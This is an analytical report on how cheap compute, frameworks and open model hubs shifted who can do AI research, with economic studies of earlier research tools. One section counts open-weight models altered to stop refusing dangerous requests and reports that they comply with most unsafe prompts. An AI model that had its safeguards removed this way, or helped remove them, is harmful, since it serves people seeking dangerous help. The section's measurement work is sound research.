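With ordinary settings, four A100s would need 41 days. A search through combinations of free techniques for faster training brought the estimate down to 18 days. Some of these techniques speed up the arithmetic, for example by compiling the model into code suited to the GPU or ignoring the last few digits of each number when multiplying. Others save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, dividing the model's data among several GPUs, or moving some of it into the computer's main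 memory. Each memory-saving technique takes extra time, but the freed space can allow the GPU to process more text at once, which sometimes more than makes up for the delay.

The 18-day training time is an estimate, made by timing a few steps on random data and multiplying, without a full run. One full run would have taken 1,728 GPU-hours, and the whole project used about 2,000. The estimate is a little optimistic because a real run would lose some time to loading data and recovering from crashes.

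Rental prices are easiest to find for the H100, and the study's figures can be used to convert A100 hours to H100 hours. Four H100s would finish the job in 8 days, so an hour on an H100 does as much of this work as 2.25 hours on an A100. EleutherAI also used A100s, so the same conversion can be used to estimate the cost of the original run.

| | A100-hours | Same work in H100-hours | Specialist clouds, $2.74 | Median advertised rate, $3.53 | Amazon on demand, $6.88 |
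|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 64 GPUs for 3 days | 4,608 | 2,048 | $5,600 | $7,200 | $14,100 |
| Replication, 4 GPUs for 18 days | 1,728 | 768 | $2,100 | $2,700 | $5,300 |

The replication is cheaper because better software cut the work by almost two-thirds. It is also easier to arrange because it fits on half of one machine, whereas the original needed eight connected machines, which half of SemiAnalysis' providers could not supply. The same 768 hours would have cost about $5,100 at the average market price of late 2023.

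A research group could find $2,100 for one run, but an experiment usually takes more than one. To compare five versions of a training method fairly, with three random starting points for each, the group would need 15 runs and about $31,600. When few people can afford such comparisons, mistakes last longer. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text. Researchers first credited much of its success to its training objective, and three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

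Buying makes more sense for a group that would keep its GPUs busy. In the study, a machine with four H100s cost about $130,000, the same as renting four at $2.74 an hour each for 494 days of continuous use. Two gaming cards cost $4,000 but would take 108 days to train the model.

A free notebook is too slow for a run this large. At peak speed, Kaggle's two T4s would do about 12.6 A100-hours of work in each week's allowance, so the run would take more than two and a half years.

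Costs rise quickly with model size. The largest Pythia model in the study has 6.9 billion weights, about as many as the student's chatbot. Pre-training it would take 170 days on four A100s or 32 days on eight H100s. The H100s would cost about $16,800 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the student can fine-tune a model of that size for the cost of one night's GPU rental.

### The compute divide since 2012

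Cheap access was supposed to matter most to people outside rich institutions. The best-known study of what happened to them is now dated, but its design is still useful. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. It starts from the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, which a neural network trained on GPUs won by an unexpectedly large margin. Computing power suddenly became far more important in AI, while much less changed in other areas of computer science.

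Their method, generalised synthetic control, is similar to Rock's use of a weighted mix of companies as a comparison group for TensorFlow. It weights conferences outside AI to match the AI conferences up to 2012, then uses them to predict how the AI conferences would have developed without the change. If it predicts that large companies would publish 20 papers at a conference in some later year, and they publish 64, the estimated effect is 44 papers.

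The largest technology companies published an average of 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted. These companies averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. The 50 highest-ranked universities published 40 more than predicted, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. A university could publish more papers than before and still fall short of the prediction.

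Ahmed and Wahed's study is strong evidence that AI research became concentrated after 2012, but weaker evidence that computing power was the reason. Companies also had private data and could pay far higher salaries, and the study cites a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Its evidence for the role of computing comes from the words in papers, which show that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. Ahmed and Wahed infer a difference in hardware from this difference in topics.

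Amazon's rented GPUs, TensorFlow and Colab all appeared during the years the study covers, but research still became concentrated. Universities might have done worse without these tools. The study can't test this because the tools were available to every university.

The divide looks even wider among the models that used the most computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, academic laboratories built about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Industry and academic hardware overlapped much more in ordinary research papers. Only about 30% of industry teams at the 2021 conference had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team.

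### What researchers do with four GPUs

More recent evidence puts a typical project at about four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most academics could use four for days at a time, and a few could use four for weeks. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined thousands of papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, and surveyed 229 first authors. Among accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the median was four and the mean was 46, because a handful of projects used enormous numbers.

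Academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers, compared with 1,425 for industry researchers, though the average institution of each type produced about eight. But much of the work started from existing models. Almost half of the papers studied models in use, and another 36% adapted or analysed them after pre-training. Only 13% were about pre-training itself, and those papers used significantly more GPUs. Similarly, in the 2024 survey, about 70% to 80% of academics used GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models, but only 17% pre-trained even models with under a billion weights.

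Papers that used more computing power were cited somewhat more. Hao and colleagues found that citations rose only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more clearly with their combined speed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, measured the link more carefully in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. For each paper that gave both the type and number of its GPUs, they multiplied the number by the peak speed of a single GPU. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most computing power had 84% to 90% of the sample's total computing speed, but only 27% to 32% of its citations.

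They then compared papers on the same topic from the same year and adjusted for the conference. Papers that used equipment ten times as fast tended to rank 3.5 percentile points higher in citations, enough to move a paper from the middle of its group to just above it. Equipment explained less than half of one percent of the differences in citations beyond what the other factors explained. Some of this weak link may exist because well-equipped laboratories also have famous authors.

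Both studies understate the importance of computing power. Many papers don't describe their equipment, and when Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper listed. Chen and colleagues measured the speed of the hardware, not how long it ran, so a weekend on eight GPUs counts the same as three months. The larger problem is that published papers cover only the projects that fitted the available equipment. A student who wanted to pre-train ten models but couldn't, and wrote a paper about something else, appears in the data as a researcher who managed well with four GPUs. In the 2024 survey, 66% of academics rated their computing clusters at three out of five or lower, and most said they would run more expensive experiments if they could.

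### Public computers for researchers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving researchers time on shared machines. Through the US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme, researchers can apply for time on national supercomputers. It approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through a competition. The pilot of a second programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the current ACCESS award ends in 2027 and that the foundation gave $35 million in September 2026 to set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR.

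ACCESS has reached more than 2,000 institutions, but a fairly small group of them does most of the computing. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the American category for the most research-intensive, made up about 71% of users of these national resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. This is partly expected, because these universities employ many of the researchers who need supercomputers. By these figures, the average R1 user consumed only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so the imbalance comes mainly from who applies and gets in, and less from how much time each user receives.

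Allen and Taufer suggest that applications might be uneven because researchers need time to write proposals and staff who know how the system works, and poorer institutions have less of both. Research spending is also uneven. Among American computing departments that award doctorates, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending near the bottom barely grew. Free notebooks require no proposal, an advantage that national supercomputers have not yet matched.

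### How far cheap access went

Chen and colleagues' data show that ordinary researchers gained computing speed but still fell behind. Among language-processing papers that described their equipment, the median combined peak speed rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, an increase of about 14 times. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the speed of four A100 GPUs. The sample includes some papers from industry, so the gain for universities alone may have been smaller.

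The computing power that companies used to train leading models grew much faster. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it doubled every six months from the early 2010s, and Allen and Taufer give a more recent figure of about five months. At those rates, it would grow between 1,000-fold and 4,000-fold in five years. That figure measures total computation and the other measures speed, so they are not strictly comparable, but longer training runs could explain only a small part of so large a gap.

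Renting GPUs does not close the gap in access to computing power, because the main obstacle at the scale AI developers use is the number of GPUs needed, not the hourly price. The long contracts these developers sign cover clusters of 24,000 GPUs or more. Even at $2.35 per GPU-hour, a low price for the newer chips in those clusters, renting 24,000 GPUs costs $494 million a year.

Cheap access made the biggest difference to people who previously had no GPU. With a free notebook, they can learn the methods, reproduce a small result or find out that an idea does not work. For a few hundred dollars they can fine-tune a model that would have been out of reach in 2010, and for a few thousand they can pre-train one with a billion weights. This helps both safety and capabilities research that can use small models or adapt large ones. Most research on how the largest models behave during pre-training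 still happens inside the companies that train them, and outsiders who want to study the finished models depend on those companies to release the weights.

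## Who gained from public hubs of pretrained models?

Frameworks and rented GPUs made research cheaper. Model hubs let most users skip pretraining, the most expensive part, so they should have helped people with little money the most. A study of Meta's LLaMA release found that activity rose more among academics than in industry, though it cannot establish that LLaMA was the reason. Open access to models also helped people who wanted to use them without their safeguards.

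### How reuse divides the bill

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. By Meta's count, pre-training the smallest one took about 82,000 GPU-hours on A100s. The next month, a Stanford group fine-tuned that model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours.

At $2.74 per H100-hour, with A100 time converted as for the Pythia run, Meta's run would cost about $100,000 and Stanford's about $29. The Stanford group also spent up to $500 on example answers from an OpenAI model, for a total of at most about $530. These figures exclude salaries, and Meta's also excludes any trial runs.

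If pre-training costs P, each fine-tuning run costs F, and N groups each pre-train and fine-tune their own model, they spend N(P + F) in total. If one company pre-trains the model and shares it, the total is P + NF, which saves (N − 1)P. With a thousand groups and a pre-training cost of $100,000, the saving is nearly $100 million.

Counting $100,000 in savings for each of the thousand groups exaggerates the benefit, because hardly any of them would have spent that much on a small project. Without the free model they would have used a weaker one, picked another question or given up. Their gain is the difference between the project they did and what they would otherwise have done, which is harder to estimate in dollars. A company that could have paid for its own model saves that money.

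Open models are also cheaper to run, partly because any cloud provider can offer them. An MIT Sloan article describes five months of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against 23 cents for open ones. Closed models still handled close to 80% of the tokens and accounted for nearly 96% of the revenue, even though OpenRouter attracts people who are willing to switch models.

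One reason is the quality of open models, which in the same research averaged about 90% of the performance of closed ones and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report puts the delay at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news story. Open models sometimes beat closed ones. On a test of web page design, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

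Companies also choose what to share. In a 2025 study of the economics of releasing advanced models, Habibi found that developers were less likely to open a model the further it was ahead of the best open model. A lead of 10 points on a 100-point quality scale was associated with a chance of release 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely than other businesses to release a model.

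Some companies that publish models have other products to sell alongside them, as cloud providers and chip makers did with frameworks. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other company, many of them tuned for their own chips (华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 2026, citing Hugging Face's summer report). Companies that have better models of their own have the least to gain from downloading someone else's.

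### Whose models people download

Hugging Face is by far the largest hub. It had 13 million users in 2025, according to its spring report (Hugging Face, 2026), and by December 2026 it hosted more than three million public models.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, analyzed the site's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user, per model, per day, and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total.

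They then looked closely at the 200 most popular models of each week, 2,875 in all, and recorded who had published them.

| Publisher | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
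| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator small enough to run on a gaming computer, brought in thousands of hobbyists who trained add-ons for particular artistic styles. Adetailer, a set of small detection models that one user had uploaded for touching up generated pictures, was level with Google's language model BERT as the most downloaded entry of the whole period. Universities' share of downloads hardly changed, and any benefit they got from hubs came mostly from using other people's models.

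The rise of individual users was less dramatic than it looks, because many of them adapt models that companies paid to pre-train. Three groups that mainly repackage models, for example by compressing them to fit on a laptop, had over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data. If a volunteer compresses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba and a thousand people download that copy, it is fair to credit those downloads to either the volunteer or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues use each method in different parts of their analysis.

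This choice matters for the other big change, the rise of Chinese developers. Estimates of their share differ by a factor of three.

| Count | Models included | Period | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, less than a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face | Models on its hub | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
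| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The first row is low because 58% of the downloads went to individuals and online groups with no recorded country. Among the rest, the Chinese share was 40%, close to Hugging Face's figure. The last row comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which leaves out image generators and the many small models that only sort or label text. It reports 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones. All three counts put China ahead by 2025 or 2026, and the size of its lead depends on what each count includes.

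Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Meta's Llama family, which they had overtaken only the previous September. The share of newly adapted models based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Qwen's lead to its small models, which are among the many sizes Alibaba releases.

Most downloads are of small models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million weights, which fits easily on a free notebook's GPU. The average was 20.8 billion because a few very large models pull it up. According to 华尔街见闻, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%.

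Larger companies also reuse models. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. Free models therefore save money for well-funded companies as well as students, though only organisations with a lot of hardware can use models of that size.

Downloads are extremely concentrated. By the summer of 2026, 1.5% of repositories had 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times. (Hugging Face's spring report credits 200 models with about half of all downloads. That is a slip, since Longpre and colleagues' figure covers all 2,875 models in their closer sample.)

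Longpre and colleagues track concentration over time with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each competitor's share. The index is 0.25 if four developers each have a quarter of downloads, and 0.52 if one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. The index for Hugging Face's models, developers and countries fell as hobbyists arrived, then began to rise again in 2025 as downloads became concentrated among a few Chinese developers.

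Researchers get less information with the models than they used to. Models with public training data made up 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% by 2025. A student can still fine-tune a model without knowing what its developer trained it on, but she will find it harder to work out why it behaves as it does.

### What a download counts

Download counts rank models fairly well, but they are a poor measure of how many people use them. A student who opens a new notebook on 20 different days and has to download the model each time counts as 20 downloads, even under the careful method of Longpre and colleagues. A company that copies the same model once to its own servers and uses it to answer a million customers counts as one download.

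Automated software accounts for some model downloads. The automatic tests for vLLM, a popular tool for running language models, download a small Meta model called OPT-125M that almost nobody uses for anything else. Old models collect downloads this way for years, so Longpre and colleagues count only a model's first year of downloads. In a revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, they repeated the analysis without this limit, and early models such as BERT made up a far larger share of the total.

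The figures also omit copies obtained elsewhere. People in China can use ModelScope, a rival hub, and cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but argue that the trends hold because other measures agree. On OpenRouter, for example, Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. This supports their conclusion about countries but doesn't show who the users are.

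Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and no public count separates safety researchers from other users. Published papers give a partial view. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied roughly 250 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to a model's weights. Of these, 87% had at least one university author, 50% had a company author, and 35% were written jointly by universities and companies. Miller and colleagues point out that universities are the most likely to publish, so companies' share of use is probably larger than these figures suggest.

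In a comparison group of 137 papers that used closed models, nearly all only sent the model questions and studied its answers. Researchers who had the weights also compressed models, joined them to other models, continued their pre-training and examined their internal workings, which some did for safety research.

In one of the most influential papers in the sample, published in 2022, university researchers used GPT-2, an open OpenAI model, to develop a faster way of handling long texts that needs less memory. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, and at least seven other papers in the sample used the technique. Developers of large models have also adopted it, which has made their models cheaper to train.

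### What happened after Meta released LLaMA

Habibi's study also contains the most direct attempt to measure what researchers did with a free model. It combines publication records with activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Habibi compared the weekly activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 other contributors, before and after Meta released LLaMA. The comparison excludes Meta's staff, who could have used the model earlier.

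As in Rock's study of TensorFlow, the effect is the rise in activity beyond that of the comparison group. The main estimates are increases of about 135% for academics and 89% for industry researchers. An academic who would otherwise have made 10 code changes a week would make about 23, and an industry researcher about 19. Across different versions of the analysis, the overall effect ranged from 40% to 140%.

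If academics and industry researchers had been equally active before the release, gains of this size would have raised the academics' share of their combined activity from 50% to about 55%. This fits the idea that a free model gives the most help to people who could not have trained one. Both groups include safety and capabilities researchers, so the result gives no direct evidence about the balance between safety and capabilities research.

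One serious weakness of the estimates is that the language-model researchers were already becoming more active relative to the others before LLaMA's release. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months earlier, and interest in the field was growing quickly. If that trend would have continued without LLaMA, a simple before-and-after comparison wrongly attributes some of the increase to LLaMA.

Second, OpenAI released GPT-4 about three weeks after LLaMA. Anyone who worked on language models then had a much better one to test and write about, while people in other fields had less reason to react. Weekly data can show a jump within those three weeks, but most of the period after LLaMA also falls after GPT-4.

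Third, Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA. At first Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but somebody leaked them within about a week. Without a list of users, Habibi could not check whether they became busier than colleagues in the same field who never used the model. The estimate therefore covers everybody in the field, including people who worked only with closed models.

The measured difference between academics and industry is somewhat more reliable than the measured size of the effect, because excitement about ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both groups. But companies keep much of their code private, so public GitHub activity could miss a large part of what industry did with LLaMA. A rise in code changes also doesn't mean an equal rise in useful results, since a project that fails after a month can generate as many changes as one that succeeds.

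The study doesn't support a precise figure, but even the lowest estimate, 40%, is large for a single release, so LLaMA plausibly made a real difference.

### Did hubs also serve careless users?

Before release, most companies train their language models to refuse dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, other people can alter the model so that it no longer refuses and upload the new version to the same hub. Four sources have tried to count these altered models on Hugging Face.

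| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Altered language models, to March 2025 | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Repositories found by keyword, 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Original altered models, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies of altered models, same period | 8,164 |
| WNYC | Models altered by one common method, 2026 | Over 6,000 |

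All four sources suggest there are thousands of altered models, and those with figures over time show a steep rise. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 42 new altered models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the number altered by one method at about 600 in 2024, a tenth of a later count.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj tested 20 of the altered models on unsafe requests. They complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

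*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on the hub, or about 1.7%. But hardly anyone who uploads an altered model could have pre-trained one, so these people have gained more from the hub than a well-equipped laboratory has.

An altered model is also weak evidence of bad intentions. Some people want one to write fiction that the original would refuse to write, and security specialists may want one to test defences. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 1,643 public programs on GitHub that were built on altered models. A language model classed 411 as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

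The counts are too high in some ways. They depend on words in a model's name or description, and Sokhansanj's search terms include "roleplay", which also turns up harmless storytelling models. 10a Labs sorted its search results with a language model, without having people check a sample, and had to discard 30% of what it found. Copies also inflate the total, since three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions that 10a Labs counted. None of the figures measures how many people used the models.

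The counts are too low in other respects. 10a Labs did not search ModelScope or other hubs, private repositories, or files people share directly. Sokhansanj left out image generators, although people routinely use altered ones to make fraudulent or pornographic pictures. The counts also leave out people who alter a model for private use and never upload it.

The largest omission from all four counts may be models made less safe by accident, because the counts cover only people who removed safeguards on purpose and advertised it. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on more than 50,000 ordinary, harmless examples and found that it had become worse at refusing dangerous requests. The same could happen to the student who trains her chatbot to stand by its answers. If it does, and she tests only whether the chatbot still gives in to stubborn users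 before uploading it, she will unknowingly publish a less safe model under a name that no keyword search would find.

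## What decides who gains when a research tool becomes cheap?

The free tools described so far did not all help the same people. Rock found that when TensorFlow became free, investors rewarded companies that already had AI staff, while Habibi found that academics' activity increased more than industry researchers' after LLaMA's release. Both results can be explained by the rule that a cheap tool helps people most when not having it was holding up their work, and that people with plenty of everything else the work needs can produce the most with it. Economists have tested parts of this rule on tools from outside machine learning, including a game controller, engineered mice and satellite images.

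### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a company research group and a university research group each spend 10 weeks writing the code for a project. The company group then waits 2 weeks for computing time, and the university group waits 40. A new tool cuts the coding to 1 week, which saves both groups 9 weeks per project. The company group now finishes in 3 weeks instead of 12, so it is four times as fast. The university group finishes in 41 weeks instead of 50, so it is only 1.22 times as fast.

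The general formula is:

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/m)

Here f is the share of the original time that the tool does not speed up, and m is how many times faster the tool makes the rest. The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much extra processors would speed up a program. In the example m is 10. For the company group f is 2/12, so the speed-up is 1/(0.167 + 0.083) = 4. For the university group f is 40/50, so the speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22.

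The speed-up can never exceed 1/f, however good the tool becomes, where f is the share of the original working time that the tool doesn't speed up. Software that wrote the code instantly would make the company group 6 times as fast and the university group only 1.25 times as fast.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that nobody does useful work while waiting. If the groups instead write the code for their next project while they wait, the gap between them widens. The university group can get through the computing queue only once every 40 weeks, however quickly it writes code, so the tool doesn't speed it up. The company group goes from one project every 10 weeks to one every 2.

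If a general tool speeds up the same tasks by the same amount for everyone, the field that spends a larger share of its time on those tasks gains proportionally more. This is true whether the field has 300 people or 100,000, because the formula does not include group size. The balance between safety and capabilities research depends on these proportional gains.

### Complements

In the example, coding tools and computing power are complements, so each is worth more to a group that has plenty of the other, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the company group's share of the projects the two groups finish.

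| What becomes cheaper | Company group, weeks per project | University group, weeks per project | Company group's share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 50 | 81% |
| Coding takes 1 week | 3 | 41 | 93% |
| Computing wait is 1 week | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 50% |

With a 40-week queue, the coding tool makes the university group 1.22 times as fast. With a one-week queue, the same tool cuts the group's time from 11 weeks to 2, making it 5.5 times as fast. A better coding tool widens the gap between the two groups in the table and concentrates research in the company, because the company already has the computing power that the tool needs. Cheaper computing narrows the gap, because the company had little waiting time left to cut.

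The formula doesn't apply to people who could not do the work at all without the tool. Someone who can't write code has no original coding time to speed up. If a tool lets her start, her gain depends on what she would have done otherwise, as it does for users of a free model. Much of the evidence from other fields is about newcomers like her.

### Tools that let newcomers in

Before 2010, a researcher who wanted a computer to follow a moving person in three dimensions usually had to either write software to infer depth from ordinary cameras, or pay $10,000 to $20,000 for an early 3D camera and write software to clean up its output. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a $150 motion sensor for its Xbox games console. A week later Héctor Martín, a Spanish computer science student, published a free driver that connected it to other devices. A novice could now collect usable 3D data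 without writing specialist code.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used the launch as a natural experiment because neither Microsoft nor the researchers had expected it to matter to science. They counted researchers' papers in a large engineering and computer science database for the four years before the launch and the four years after, and compared people who worked on motion sensing with similar researchers who did not. After the launch, established motion-sensing researchers published 9% more than their comparison group, and newcomers to the subject published 65% more. The newcomers' average rose from 1.07 papers a year to 1.68, while their comparison group's average fell from 1.09 to 1.02.

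Some of the 65% comes from how Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers, as people who first published on motion sensing after the launch. Everyone in that group therefore had at least one new paper on a new subject. The gain remained when they left out the motion-sensing papers, but people who branch out may be having a productive few years anyway. The evidence is stronger for which group gained more than for how much more it gained.

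The Kinect replaced two things that established laboratories had and newcomers lacked, a costly camera and the skill to process its output. Furman and Teodoridis think the skill mattered more, though they accept that the lower price may have encouraged outsiders to experiment. Outsiders often still needed help. Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, found that cheap motion sensing reduced research teams' need for motion-sensing specialists and brought in specialists from other fields. These newcomers joined by working with generalists, who complemented the Kinect because they knew enough to connect the two subjects.

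Sometimes the barrier to using a tool is permission. DuPont held patents on Cre-lox, which lets scientists alter a gene in chosen tissues of a mouse, and on the Onco method, which produces mice prone to cancer. Academics had to buy costly licences and report their progress to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

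The agreements did not cover mice made with the more common knock-out method, so Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) used those mice as a comparison group in *Of Mice and Academics*. They linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them and tracked who cited those papers, since scientists who use a mouse customarily cite its original paper. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) summarises the results. After the agreements, most of the new citations to Cre-lox and Onco mice came from newcomers, and the citing papers covered more new subjects. Papers that cited knock-out mice kept covering fewer new subjects over time. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new mice, which weaker patent protection could have discouraged.

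Laboratories that already had the mice could carry on as before. The licence fee had mainly stopped people with untested ideas, who would not pay a large sum up front for an experiment that might fail. This effect is easy to miss because the projects a fee prevents leave no record.

Satellite images from NASA's Landsat programme offer a third test. A private company ran the programme from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 an image and banned customers from sharing them. In 1995 the US government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied about 24,000 papers that used Landsat.

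Clouds and technical faults had left Landsat with many good images of some places and few of others. Nagaraj and colleagues divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and compared well-covered blocks with poorly covered ones. They reasoned that easier access should matter more where there were more images. After 1995, the number of papers about well-covered blocks tripled relative to the others. The number of highly cited papers rose sixfold, though from a very small base. Earth and environmental science as a whole showed no sudden change around 1995.

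Most of the growth in Landsat papers came from universities outside the world's top 50 and from countries outside the high-income group. The evidence on this point is weaker, because research in China and elsewhere was expanding in the 1990s for other reasons. Nagaraj and colleagues also assigned each paper with authors in several countries to the poorest of those countries, so some of the growth outside rich countries was joint work with richer partners. The universities outside the top 50 were also not all poor, since they included those ranked around 150th.

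Newcomers to Landsat also studied different places and subjects. They introduced 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had covered, about twice as many as established users. Many of these places were near the newcomers' homes. One paper used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China's Sichuan province, a subject that scientists elsewhere might never have chosen. Local knowledge was the complement to the images, and it was common in places with little research money.

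Permission to share probably helped poorer researchers more than the price cut did. A typical study of change over time needed at least six images, which still cost $15,000 in total after 1995. But a scientist who knew someone with the right images could now get them for free.

### When access was not enough

Some cheap tools helped a narrower group. Bitnet, a computer network that began in 1981, let academics exchange email and files years before the World Wide Web. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) studied papers that 270 American universities published in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Universities joined Bitnet in different years, so they could compare pairs in which both universities had joined with the other pairs.

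Once both universities in a pair had joined the network, they were about 40% more likely to publish a joint paper in a given year. Agrawal and Goldfarb found no significant change when only one had joined, as expected if the network was responsible, since people can only exchange email if both are connected. Joint papers were rare to begin with, and an average pair published one in about one year out of 750.

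They then ranked the universities by research funding and split them into three tiers of 90. The chance of a joint paper rose by 133% for pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university. It also rose for pairs of middle-tier universities, but not significantly for any other kind of pair. Total output in the seven journals rose only at middle-tier universities, though Agrawal and Goldfarb are cautious about this result because universities that were already improving may have joined sooner. The number of papers in these journals stayed fairly constant, so the study measures who wrote them and can't show whether Bitnet led to more research overall.

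Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that Bitnet let universities divide up research. A top university with expensive equipment could run an experiment and send the data to a partner elsewhere for analysis. Middle-tier universities had the skills for part of a project but not the means for all of it, so poor communication was holding them back. Top-tier universities already had many partners. Bottom-tier universities had the same access to email but did not gain, which may mean they were also short of staff and equipment.

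Email benefited pairs of top-tier and middle-tier universities several times more when they were close together, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University. People who could also meet in person gained the most, even though email saved the most money over long distances.

Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared university patenting in areas where the local university had joined Bitnet with areas where it joined later. Joining added about 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 local people, or about a third of the average after joining. The estimated gain is about 11% with a statistical method better suited to universities that rarely patent. The average patent received 13% fewer citations, so the additional patents were probably somewhat less important.

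Nearly all the gain in patents went to universities in less densely populated areas, where inventors had fewer potential partners nearby. More than half of the gain came from teams with at least one new member. Universities that already patented more than most also seemed to gain more, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two patterns are compatible because email could give an isolated university with good inventors the contacts it lacked, but could do little for one without inventors.

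CRISPR, a method of editing DNA, is the clearest example of a cheap tool that few people could use. The non-profit Addgene began selling academics the basic biological tools for $65 each in 2012 and 2013. Neil Thompson and Samantha Zyontz matched these orders to later publications, and *Samantha Zyontz on CRISPR Adoption* (2018), a post on the innovation law blog Written Description, gives the results. Of 164,993 American authors in genetic engineering, about 3,000 (1.81%) ordered the tools between 2012 and 2014, and about 340 of those (11.3%) went on to publish a paper with CRISPR. Some of the others may have succeeded too late for the study to count them.

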